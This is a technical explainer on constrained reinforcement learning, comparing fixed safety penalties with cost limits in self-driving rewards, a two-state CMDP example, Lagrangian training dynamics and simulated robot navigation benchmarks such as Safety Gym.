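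*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a similar system built with a map of Tartu, Estonia. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and hitting another vehicle subtracts C(1 + 0.1v), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second and the highest weight, a collision subtracts 2, which is the reward for eight waypoints or about 40 seconds of driving. If a trip has eight waypoints 50 metres apart, and the small rewards for lane-keeping and speed are ignored, the indifference point is about 0.4 km per collision. Even this strictest setting is more lenient than the reward in *LeTS-Drive*.

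The indifference point measures how much crashing a reward function allows, but a car trained on that reward may crash far less. A skilled driver can avoid most collisions by braking slightly, which loses almost no progress, so even a small crash penalty is enough to make braking the better choice. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding a crash means giving up a lot of progress, as it does for the car stuck behind an obstacle.

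In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) argue that changing the reward weights is not enough, because the usual crash penalty arrives only on impact. Their reward also penalises the car for getting too close to other vehicles, given how quickly each could stop. They scaled every term from 0 to 1 and ranked the terms by priority, with each step down the ranking cutting the weight to a quarter.

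At intersections with half the maximum traffic, the new risk term cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of drives, but the share of drives that left the road rose from 0.2 to 7.3 per cent. In the heaviest traffic, collisions fell from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent, while drives that left the road rose from none to 12.8 per cent. The reward still penalises waiting. Under the published weights, a stationary car loses 0.125 per step for missing its desired speed, and the penalty for a collision at very low speed is 25, so 200 steps of waiting are penalised as much as that collision.

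### An exchange rate in every sum

Any reward that adds progress and harm contains an exchange rate between them, like the delivery robot's rate between parcels and injuries. This is true whether the designer calculated the rate or reached it by adjusting weights until the car drove well. A no-worsening constraint on total reward uses the same exchange rate.

Settings that seem unrelated to safety can change how much risk is worth taking. Tripling the time limit at the intersection more than halved the distance per collision at which driving broke even. In the reward used by Jaeger and colleagues, a crash halfway along the route gives 51 points less than finishing, but a crash with 1 per cent of the route left gives only 2 points less.

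Adding penalties into a single reward also sets how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 from the reward for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so hitting two pedestrians counts the same as hitting three vehicles. Anything the reward omits goes unpenalised. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, about 16 per cent involved a car that had used the oncoming lane to avoid the line.

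Designers can avoid choosing weights by ranking the rules and comparing actions by the most important rule each one breaks. The 2024 review recommends this approach, known as a Rulebook. But when the same researchers built a reward on a Rulebook in 2025, they turned the ranking back into a weighted sum for training and gave progress a high weight so that the car would not stay still. Designers can also check before training how a reward trades safety against other goals. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to test a reward's logic against a model of the car, including whether other rewards can make up for a loss of safety reward.

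Knox and colleagues suggest stating every term of the reward in money. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would subtract $11.60 from the value of a trip. Passengers, regulators and people who live along the route could then argue about that figure.

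## A two-state problem that no single weighted reward solves

Stating every harm in money would make the exchange rate easier to argue about, but the agent would still maximise a weighted sum. A regulator may prefer to cap the average amount of harm, as a constrained MDP does with its limit *d* on the expected cost C(π). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses a problem with two states and one decision to show that a designer cannot always replace such a limit by writing a price for harm into the reward.

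### One decision on the left

An agent that starts in the right-hand state can only stay there, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. An agent that starts in the left-hand state can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The negative cost of staying on the right offsets costs elsewhere. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, and the limit on expected cost is 0.

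A policy here is a single number, the probability *p* of staying left. Its expected return and expected cost are

J = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

C = 0.75(1 − p) − 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.75p

The cost is within the limit when *p* is at least 2/3. The return falls as *p* rises, so the best policy stays left with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. Under this limit, the agent can move right on a quarter of all runs.

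A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and this problem has only two such policies. Always moving right earns 1 but has a cost of 0.5, which breaks the limit. Always staying left meets the limit but earns only 0.25, half what the random policy earns.

If the designer drops the limit and instead subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, then for an agent on the left, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0.

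| Weight λ on cost | Best policy on the left | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | always move right | 1 | 0.5 |
| exactly 1 | any | 0.25 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| above 1 | always stay | 0.25 | −0.25 |

With a weight below 1, the agent breaks the limit, and with a weight above 1, it is too cautious. At exactly 1, every policy has a weighted score of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to pick *p* = 2/3 over any other value.

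The delivery robot has the same problem. Its best plan under the limit of 0.01 injuries mixes market and canal trips. But with any penalty other than 500, one route scores higher and the robot always takes it, while at exactly 500 every mixture scores the same.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Altman's general theory describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is its occupancy measure:

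x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers sum to 1. For the best policy in the example, *x* is 0.5 for staying on the left, 0.25 for moving right and 0.25 for staying on the right.

Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so finding the best policy becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

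maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
- Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state *s*. The second condition requires that the agent be in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The designer converts a solution into a policy by dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by the sum of *x* over all actions in *s*, which gives the probability of choosing *a* in that state. In the example, 0.5 divided by 0.75 gives the 2/3 probability of staying left. Policies that remember the past can do no better, because for each of them some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure.

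The best policy is random because the cost limit changes the shape of the set of possible occupancy measures. Without the limit, this set is a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the deterministic policies. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may tie along a whole edge, so some deterministic policy is always among the best in an ordinary MDP. A cost limit cuts the solid and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where the policies are random. In the example, the solid is a line from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, and the limit cuts it at 2/3. Changing λ changes which end of the line scores highest, but it never makes a point in the middle the only best one.

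A CMDP with *n* limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most *n* states, so a robot with a million states and one cost limit needs to randomise in at most one of them.

### A zero duality gap

The usual way to handle the limit is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The constrained problem can be viewed as a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize L and an opponent chooses the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ, but if the policy meets the limit, the opponent can lower L only to J(π). The best value the policy player can achieve by moving first is therefore the optimal value of the constrained problem.

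If the opponent moves first, the policy player faces an ordinary MDP with reward *r* − λ*c*. In the two-state example, the best reply to λ is worth

max(1 − 0.5λ, 0.25 + 0.25λ)

The opponent minimizes this by choosing λ = 1, where it equals 0.5, which is also the best return under the limit. The difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is therefore zero. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the same exchange of moves for a broad class of problems that includes CMDPs.

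A zero gap means only that two numbers are equal, so it does not guarantee that the right multiplier can replace the limit. From λ = 1, the designer learns that the best return is 0.5 and that loosening the limit by 0.01 would raise it by 0.01, but not which of the tied policies meets the limit. Zahavy and colleagues prove that in some problems no fixed reward, weighted sum or otherwise, has exactly the right set of best policies. This is because any fixed reward makes at least one deterministic policy optimal, and sometimes every deterministic policy is wrong.

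Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't tell her how to play. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only an even mix protects her. In the two-state problem, every policy scores 0.5 when λ = 1. But the policy with *p* = 0.5 has a cost of 0.125, so an opponent could cut its score to 0.25 by raising λ to 3. At *p* = 2/3 the cost is 0, so changing λ doesn't affect the score.

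### Why the multiplier has to keep moving

Training methods for CMDPs play this game in rounds. They improve the policy for the current λ, measure its cost, and then adjust the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how strongly λ reacts. A broken limit raises λ, and unused room lowers it.

Suppose λ starts at 0.97, η is 0.2, and the agent learns the best policy in each round. The agent first moves right every time, at a cost of 0.5, so λ rises to 1.07. It then always stays left, at a cost of −0.25, and λ falls to 1.02. It stays left again, λ returns to 0.97, and the cycle repeats. The designer's final policy depends on the round in which training stops.

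Over each cycle, the agent stays left in two rounds out of three, which is the right proportion. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that if both players use suitable learning rules, the average of the occupancy measures approaches a solution, with an error proportional to 1/√K after K rounds. The reward has to keep changing, but each round needs only an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

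To use the average, a designer can store every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and can be dangerous, because the chosen policy may far exceed the limit. In the cycle above, one in three stored policies has an expected cost of 0.5, when the limit is 0. People usually deploy the last policy instead, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

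Szepesvári's remedy is to change the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent should take the first action half the time. When the multiplier changed faster, the probability of taking the first action settled at 0.5, though slowly and after many swings. When the policy changed faster, that probability kept swinging between 0 and 1. He found that nearly all the CMDP papers with two learning speeds had made the policy change faster. He had not seen a complete proof that his remedy works.

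Lu and colleagues stop the swings with an augmented Lagrangian, an old tool from optimisation that adds a penalty for the square of the violation. While the policy is over the limit, the weight on cost becomes

λ + β(C(π) − d)

where β is a fixed positive number. The weight now depends on how much harm the current policy causes. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 4 in the two-state problem. If the agent drifts from *p* = 2/3 to *p* = 0.5, its cost rises to 0.125 and the weight rises to 1.5, which makes staying left more attractive again. The tie has gone, and *p* = 2/3 is the only best policy.

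The method doesn't require the right λ in advance. Starting from λ = 0 with β = 4, its update rule produces multipliers of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The probabilities of staying left in the first four rounds are 1/3, 1/2, 7/12 and 5/8, and they keep rising towards 2/3.

Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy can come within any chosen ε of the best return while exceeding the limit by no more than about ε. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε² and the total number of policy updates as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error can take 64 times as many updates. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state in a table, and it requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. It extends to a simple class of policies built from hand-chosen features, if those features can represent the required policies almost exactly. For neural networks, they report only experiments.

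They also tested their method on a small grid world with a cliff. A standard method that alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier kept oscillating, while theirs converged smoothly. PPO-Lagrangian, a popular method with no such guarantee, did about as well as theirs in one comparison. Their method's final policy is still random, and the proof bounds only its average cost.

### When the policy must not be random

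A designer may not want a randomized policy because, as Szepesvári points out, randomness raises awkward questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation, for instance in a self-driving car. But restricting the agent to deterministic policies can make the problem much harder. He recounts that Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of limits is NP-hard.

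The proof uses the problem of finding a tour of a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. An agent moves around the network and earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point, with γ = 1/2. A loop of N steps from the start has a return of 1/(1 − (1/2)ᴺ). In a network of four points, a full tour returns 16/15, while loops of two and three steps return 4/3 and 8/7. An upper and a lower limit can fix the return at exactly 16/15. A deterministic policy that meets both limits must follow a full tour, so a quick way to tell whether such a policy exists would also tell whether a tour exists.

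If the agent may randomise, the same check can be done with a linear programme. With only one limit, the deterministic check is easy too, because the designer can find the policy with the lowest cost and see whether that cost is within the limit. But Szepesvári cites a 1994 proof that, in a related setting, finding the deterministic policy with the best return within the limit is NP-hard.

### What a single reward can express

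Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints of this kind. Whether he is right depends partly on what it means for a reward to express a goal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider two standards a reward might have to meet. One is only that it make the desired policy optimal. Every deterministic policy that doesn't depend on the past has a reward that meets this standard, such as one that rewards the agent for each action the policy would take. But the designer has to know the policy already to write that reward, which defeats the purpose of training.

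The stricter meaning requires the reward to rank all policies in the right order. Skalse and Abate prefer it because training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Maximising one reward once another has passed a threshold does not produce a ranking of this kind, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

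Under the limit, policies in the two-state problem get better as *p* rises to 2/3 and worse after that. No fixed reward can reproduce this ranking, because its return is a straight line in *p* and can only rise, fall or stay level over the whole range.

Abel and colleagues studied three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each one, they found tasks that no reward depending only on the current step can express. In one example, an agent chooses between the same two actions in each of two states, and the two acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions must be equally good in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states, are optimal as well. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable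 reward or reports that none exists.

Limits can express this task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, takes a discounted count of how often the agent chooses the second action, with a discount factor of 0.9, and requires the total to lie between 2 and 8. An agent that never chooses the action scores 0 and one that always chooses it scores 10, so both fail. The two acceptable policies score within the limits. Miura proves that enough limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

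This may take as many limits as there are unacceptable policies, and ten states with two actions each give 1,024 deterministic policies. Cost limits also cannot permit two policies while forbidding a random mixture of them, because the mixture meets every limit that both policies meet.

Bowling and colleagues give an example of how a constraint violates the independence axiom. It can be restated with a limit of 0 on average cost:

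| Option | Average reward | Average cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a fair coin decides between (reward 1, cost 1) and (reward 0, cost −1) | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B: reward 1, cost 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | no |
| A or a safe outcome (reward 0, cost −1), at even odds | 0.25 | −0.5 | yes |
| B or the same safe outcome, at even odds | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But after mixing each with the same safe outcome, the designer prefers the mixture containing B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. The designer's preferences also violate the continuity axiom. A is better than the safe outcome, but mixing A with even a tiny chance of an outcome with reward 0 and cost 1 breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than the safe outcome, so no odds make the mixture and the safe outcome equally good.

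Someone who accepts the independence axiom can treat this as a fault in the constraint. If the two-state agent starts on the left with probability *q* > 1/2, its best probability of staying there is (2*q* − 1)/*q*, which is 1/3 when *q* = 0.6 and 8/9 when *q* = 0.9. An agent that started on the left therefore acts differently depending on how likely it was to start on the right. That looks irrational if choices should depend only on what can still happen. But a regulator who caps the total pollution from a group of factories wants this kind of dependence, because how much one factory may emit depends on how much the others emit.

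Zahavy and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that reward is enough, as their paper's title says, but only if the reward may change during training. Szepesvári also sees value in studying problems with a single reward, because algorithms that improve a policy gradually can be reused with changing weights.

### Putting the spent budget into the state

Sometimes a reward fails only because the state leaves something out. Bowling and colleagues note that in the task with two acceptable patterns of action, the reward can favour doing the opposite next if the state records what the agent did before. Adding information to the state also works for some cost limits.

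*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai et al., 2023) adds the cost so far to the state. The agent receives its normal reward unless the run's total cost exceeds the limit, in which case it loses λ times that total. In one example, an electric car must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. The car should drive differently on the same road depending on whether its battery is full or nearly empty, so a policy based only on the road cannot be right in both cases.

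How well a single reward then works depends on what the designer wants to limit.

| Quantity limited | What the new reward achieves |
|---|---|
| Total cost of every run | An infinite penalty gives the best policy |
| Chance that a run goes over budget | With a modified penalty, the best policy for some chance level, which λ determines |
| Average amount by which runs go over budget | With another modified penalty, the best policy for some level, which λ determines |
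| Average total cost | A large enough penalty keeps the policy within the limit, but may cost it reward |

For a chosen chance α of going over a budget *d*, Jiang and colleagues prove that their basic penalty is large enough if

λ ≥ (J_free − J_strict)/(αd)

J_free is the best return with no limit, and J_strict is the best return if no run may go over budget. If J_free is 20, J_strict is 10, the budget is 2 and α is 5 per cent, then λ = 100 is enough. The designer has to know both returns, or a bound on their difference, to use the formula.

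The two-state problem shows why the results are weaker for averages and probabilities. The agent makes its only decision before incurring any cost, so recording the cost so far adds no information. Suppose the limit is now a 25 per cent chance of moving right. If the penalty for moving, λ, is below 1, the agent moves right on 75 per cent of runs. If λ is above 1, it never does. A designer can get 25 per cent only by setting λ to exactly 1, where the agent's options tie.

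Wachi and colleagues use a similar variable to turn a limit on a run's total cost into a limit on each step. They track the remaining budget *b*, which starts at *d* and changes after each step:

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ_c

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs. If no step costs more than the remaining budget, the whole run stays within the limit. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, steps that cost 4 and 3 leave 3 for the rest of the run. The rule is exact when every run must meet the limit, and a component that blocks actions can apply it one step at a time.

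### What an average limit permits

A CMDP controls average harm, and very different kinds of harm can have the same average. Suppose a factory runs 20 hours a day and releases solvent into a river. The cost is the kilograms of solvent released per day, and four operating plans all average about 10 kg.

| Plan | Average of at most 10 kg a day | At most a 1% chance of exceeding 10 kg in a day | Never more than 10 kg in a day | Never more than 1 kg in an hour |
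|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg every hour | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| 10 kg in a single hour each day | meets | meets | meets | breaks |
| 10,000 kg in one hour with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day, otherwise nothing | meets | meets | breaks | breaks |
| A coin flip each day between nothing and 1 kg every hour | meets | breaks | breaks | meets |

The average limit allows all four plans, including the one that may poison the river. The chance limit also allows that plan, because it depends only on how often the factory exceeds 10 kg, not on by how much. A limit on the average overshoot, one of the types that Jiang and colleagues study, would rule it out. The disaster plan exceeds 10 kg by an average of 9.99 kg a day and the coin-flip plan by 5 kg, so a limit of 1 kg rules out both.

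The third limit is an almost-sure constraint, meaning it must hold every day with probability 1. It rules out the disaster but allows the factory to release a whole day's solvent in one hour, which might kill the fish. The hourly limit, which applies in every state the factory can be in, prevents this but allows the coin-flip plan to release 20 kg in a day. A designer who cares about both the hourly peak and the daily total needs both limits.

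The average limit does give some protection against disasters. If costs are never negative, the chance that a run's total cost is at least *k* times the limit is at most 1/*k*. The 10,000 kg release is 1,000 times the 10 kg limit, so the limit allows it on at most 1 day in 1,000, on average. When the cost counts visits to unsafe states, the probability of any visit is at most the average number of visits, as Wachi and colleagues explain. A limit of 0.01 injuries per shift therefore ensures that at most 1 per cent of the delivery robot's shifts include an injury. An average limit controls harms of similar size reasonably well, but it is a poor safeguard when a single accident can be a thousand times worse than the usual one.

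Credits remove even this protection, because safe runs can offset harmful ones. In the two-state problem, runs that start on the left have an average cost of 1/3, above the limit of 0. The policy meets the limit only because runs that start on the right each earn a credit of 1. If the two states were towns, all the harm would fall on the left-hand town, in a random third of its runs. Discounting the cost can also hide late injuries, just as discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

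A designer can instead require the limit to hold separately from each starting state. Szepesvári describes work by colleagues at DeepMind that imposes a limit from many starting states at once. In the two-state problem, this would force the agent to always stay left, reducing the return from 0.5 to 0.25. Wachi and colleagues likewise expect that requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 will increase safety and reduce reward. Such constraints can also be impossible to meet. If a pipe at the factory might burst whatever the operators do, no plan can guarantee that the daily total stays within 10 kg, so the designer has to limit the average total, the chance of exceeding 10 kg or the overshoot.

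## Penalties and constraints compared in simulated robot navigation

A cost limit can express requirements that no fixed weight on harm reproduces. This helps a designer only if training finds a policy that stays within the limit and still completes the task. Researchers have tested this mostly on simulated robots that must reach a goal without touching hazards.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built a set of simulated robot navigation tests. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced them, describes a hazard penalty as a fixed deduction from reward for each collision, and a constraint as a deduction that training adjusts until the collision rate is acceptable.

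Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The things to avoid include dangerous circles on the ground, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. The three robots, three objectives and two densities of hazards combine to make 18 tasks.

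The robot earns reward for progress and for completing the task. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot may spend up to 2.5 per cent of its time in contact with hazards. The hazards are circles that are not solid, so a robot that ignores the cost can drive through them.

### How the algorithms update a policy

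Ray and colleagues started from two standard algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both run the current policy, estimate the advantage of each action (how much more return it brings than the policy's average from that state), and make the better actions more likely. Both keep each change small, because the estimates come from the old policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it. TRPO caps the average difference between the old and new action probabilities. PPO uses an objective that stops increasing once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20 per cent.

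The Lagrangian versions combine this with the moving multiplier λ:

1. Run the policy for a batch of steps (30,000 for Point and Car) and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate two advantages for each action, A for reward and A_C for cost.
3. Adjust λ by comparing the average cost per episode with the limit of 25.
4. Update the policy by TRPO or PPO, using A − λA_C as the advantage.

Suppose cutting through a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.2. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is 0.1, so the robot does it more often, while at λ = 2 the combined advantage is −0.1, so the robot does it less often.

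Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, works out a new weight on cost at every update. It looks for the change Δ in the policy's parameters that solves

maximise g·Δ subject to (C − d) + a·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and a are the directions in which return and cost rise fastest, C is the current cost, and H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second keeps the step small. If the cost is 40 and the largest allowed step would cut it by only 5, no step can satisfy both conditions. CPO then uses the whole step to reduce cost, whatever the effect on reward.

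*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in CPO's update: CPO estimates costs from a sample of runs, replaces curved functions with simpler approximations, and inverts a large matrix only approximately.

Zhang and colleagues also restate CPO's guarantee, which bounds how far an ideal update can exceed the limit. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a cost advantage of 1 in the worst state, it allows an excess of about 1,400, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1.

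### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per task, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as multiples of the result for PPO, which ignored the cost.

| Algorithm | Return at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
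| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The first two columns describe the policy at the end of training, and the last counts every unsafe step during training. The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but lost two-thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but more than half of the excess cost remained. This overturned the 2017 finding, which had favoured CPO. Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than those in earlier tests.

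Returns differed widely between robots, which the averages do not show. TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 0.565 of PPO's return with Point but only 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was zero. PPO without a limit readily learned to make Doggo walk, but with the limit the agents achieved little or nothing, much like the delivery robot that stays in its depot.

These experiments compared agents that had a cost limit with agents whose reward left out hazards. No agent had a fixed penalty for hazards, so the results do not show whether constraints work better than penalties.

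### When a collision ends the episode

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a penalty in a modified version of PointGoal1, a task in which the Point robot has to reach goals among a moderate number of hazards. In their version, touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO with a version of TRPO that uses their self-estimated penalty. They trained each algorithm ten times and set a cost limit of 0 for the two constrained methods.

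The first three algorithms learned to rush towards the goal, which gave high returns but often ended in an early collision. The learned penalty greatly reduced both the failure rate and the total number of failures during training. Its return was lower, partly because the agent is rewarded for every bit of movement towards the goal and gets less reward when it takes a detour.

Ending the episode at a collision favours the penalty, because the theory behind it covers only unsafe states that end the episode. An episode can now contain at most one collision, so no policy can reach the original cost limit of 25, and that limit gives a constrained method no reason to avoid hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it, but they report that a limit of 0 worked best.

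With a limit of 0, the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because the cost is never negative. TRPO-Lagrangian then becomes a hazard penalty that grows at a speed set by the multiplier's step size. For example, with a step size of 0.05 and a collision in every second episode, λ rises by 0.025 per update and needs 400 updates to reach 10, but the Point runs of Ray and colleagues had only about 333. The learned penalty, by contrast, can jump to its full size as soon as the value estimates spread out, which may explain part of its advantage. The theory of constrained training also usually assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is 0.

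A fairer test would set a small positive limit, such as one collision in 20 episodes, and compare returns at equal failure rates. The learned penalty did beat two standard constrained methods on a task where any collision is final. It also led to fewer unsafe contacts on the original PointGoal1, where its agent struggled to earn reward, but the constrained agents were allowed up to 25.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues. They say TRPO had the highest cumulative cost in that benchmark, followed by TRPO-Lagrangian and then CPO. In the original figures, however, CPO had a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's cost over training was 0.646 of PPO's, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.265 of PPO's. CPO's cost was also higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's in every subset of tasks that Ray and colleagues list.

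### Searching for the right weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a practical case for constraints. Working partly at the games company Ubisoft, they wanted to control how video game characters behave. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time.

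The researchers first tried penalties. They tested seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
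| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

With constraints, the designer directly sets limits on the percentage of time the agent spends on each behaviour. Each cost is 1 when the agent shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time spent on that behaviour. Limits can be hard to choose for other kinds of cost. Roy and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal.

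The standard Lagrangian method handled each requirement well on its own. With five requirements at once, the agent met them all but failed the main task entirely. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. The agent broke some of the other limits early in training, learned the task, and then returned to within the limits. It learned faster still when the multiplier for this sixth constraint could also raise the weight on the main reward, which gives the agent credit for partial progress.

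They also had to stop the multipliers from growing without bound. In one test, the agent trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible rule never to touch the ground, then for 2.5 million under a rule it could meet. The multiplier kept growing during the first period until training collapsed. Rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 prevented this, but it can leave little weight for the task. With five constraints and equal weights, the main reward gets a sixth of the total.

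The search over weights used more than a billion simulated steps for the three requirements, while a run with all five constraints took 10 million. But the penalties were at some disadvantage, because each combination of weights was run only once, for 3 million steps, less than a third as long as the five-constraint runs, and the grid was coarse, with seven values per weight. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search would help. Their results concern the trained agent, which was allowed to break the limits while it learned.

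### Evidence for penalties

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) found in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* that penalties worked better than a constraint. They trained a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach goals using 11 distance readings and no map. In the main tests, the robot could pass through obstacles, and each collision had a cost of 1.

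One version of PPO subtracted this cost from the reward. Another used a penalty based on simple rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". The program sampled situations similar to the robot's current one and penalised the policy according to how often it would choose the forbidden action, so the robot could learn to avoid collisions it had not yet experienced. Checking 100 samples took about 0.05 seconds, and the result was within 1 per cent of that from a formal verification, which took over two and a half minutes.

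Marchesini and colleagues compared both with a Lagrangian version of PPO. They set its cost limit to the average cost of the agent with the collision penalty. They trained each method ten times and tested the best policies in a larger space with unfamiliar obstacles.

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety signal | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| Penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
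| Penalty from rules | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

The agent trained with the rule-based penalty reached three times as many goals as the Lagrangian agent at about the same cost. This is stronger evidence for the rules than for penalties, because the Lagrangian agent learned only from collisions, and a designer could use the same rules to define a cost with a limit. The agent trained with the plain collision penalty is a better comparison because it had the same information as the Lagrangian agent. It reached 2.6 times as many goals with 1.4 times the collision cost, so neither method was better on both measures. The Lagrangian agent kept its collisions low, but it reached so few goals that it had more collisions per goal than the agent with no safety signal.

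Marchesini and colleagues argue that constrained methods learn slowly because they need a separate estimate of future cost, and an agent has to visit many unsafe states to learn that estimate from a signal that appears only when it hits something. They also argue that constraints restrict exploration and can leave the agent stuck in a poor policy. Roy and colleagues' agent, for example, met five requirements but never reached its goal.

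### When a finite penalty gives the constrained solution

The penalties so far apply to every unit of harm. In optimisation, a penalty method usually penalises only the amount by which the total exceeds the limit:

maximise J(π) − ρφ(C(π) − d)

where ρ is the size of the penalty and φ is zero for any policy within the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, explain that the shape of φ decides whether a finite ρ can reproduce the constrained solution exactly. A smooth function, such as the square of the excess, generally needs an infinite ρ. Some functions with a sharp corner at the limit need only a finite one, under further mathematical conditions.

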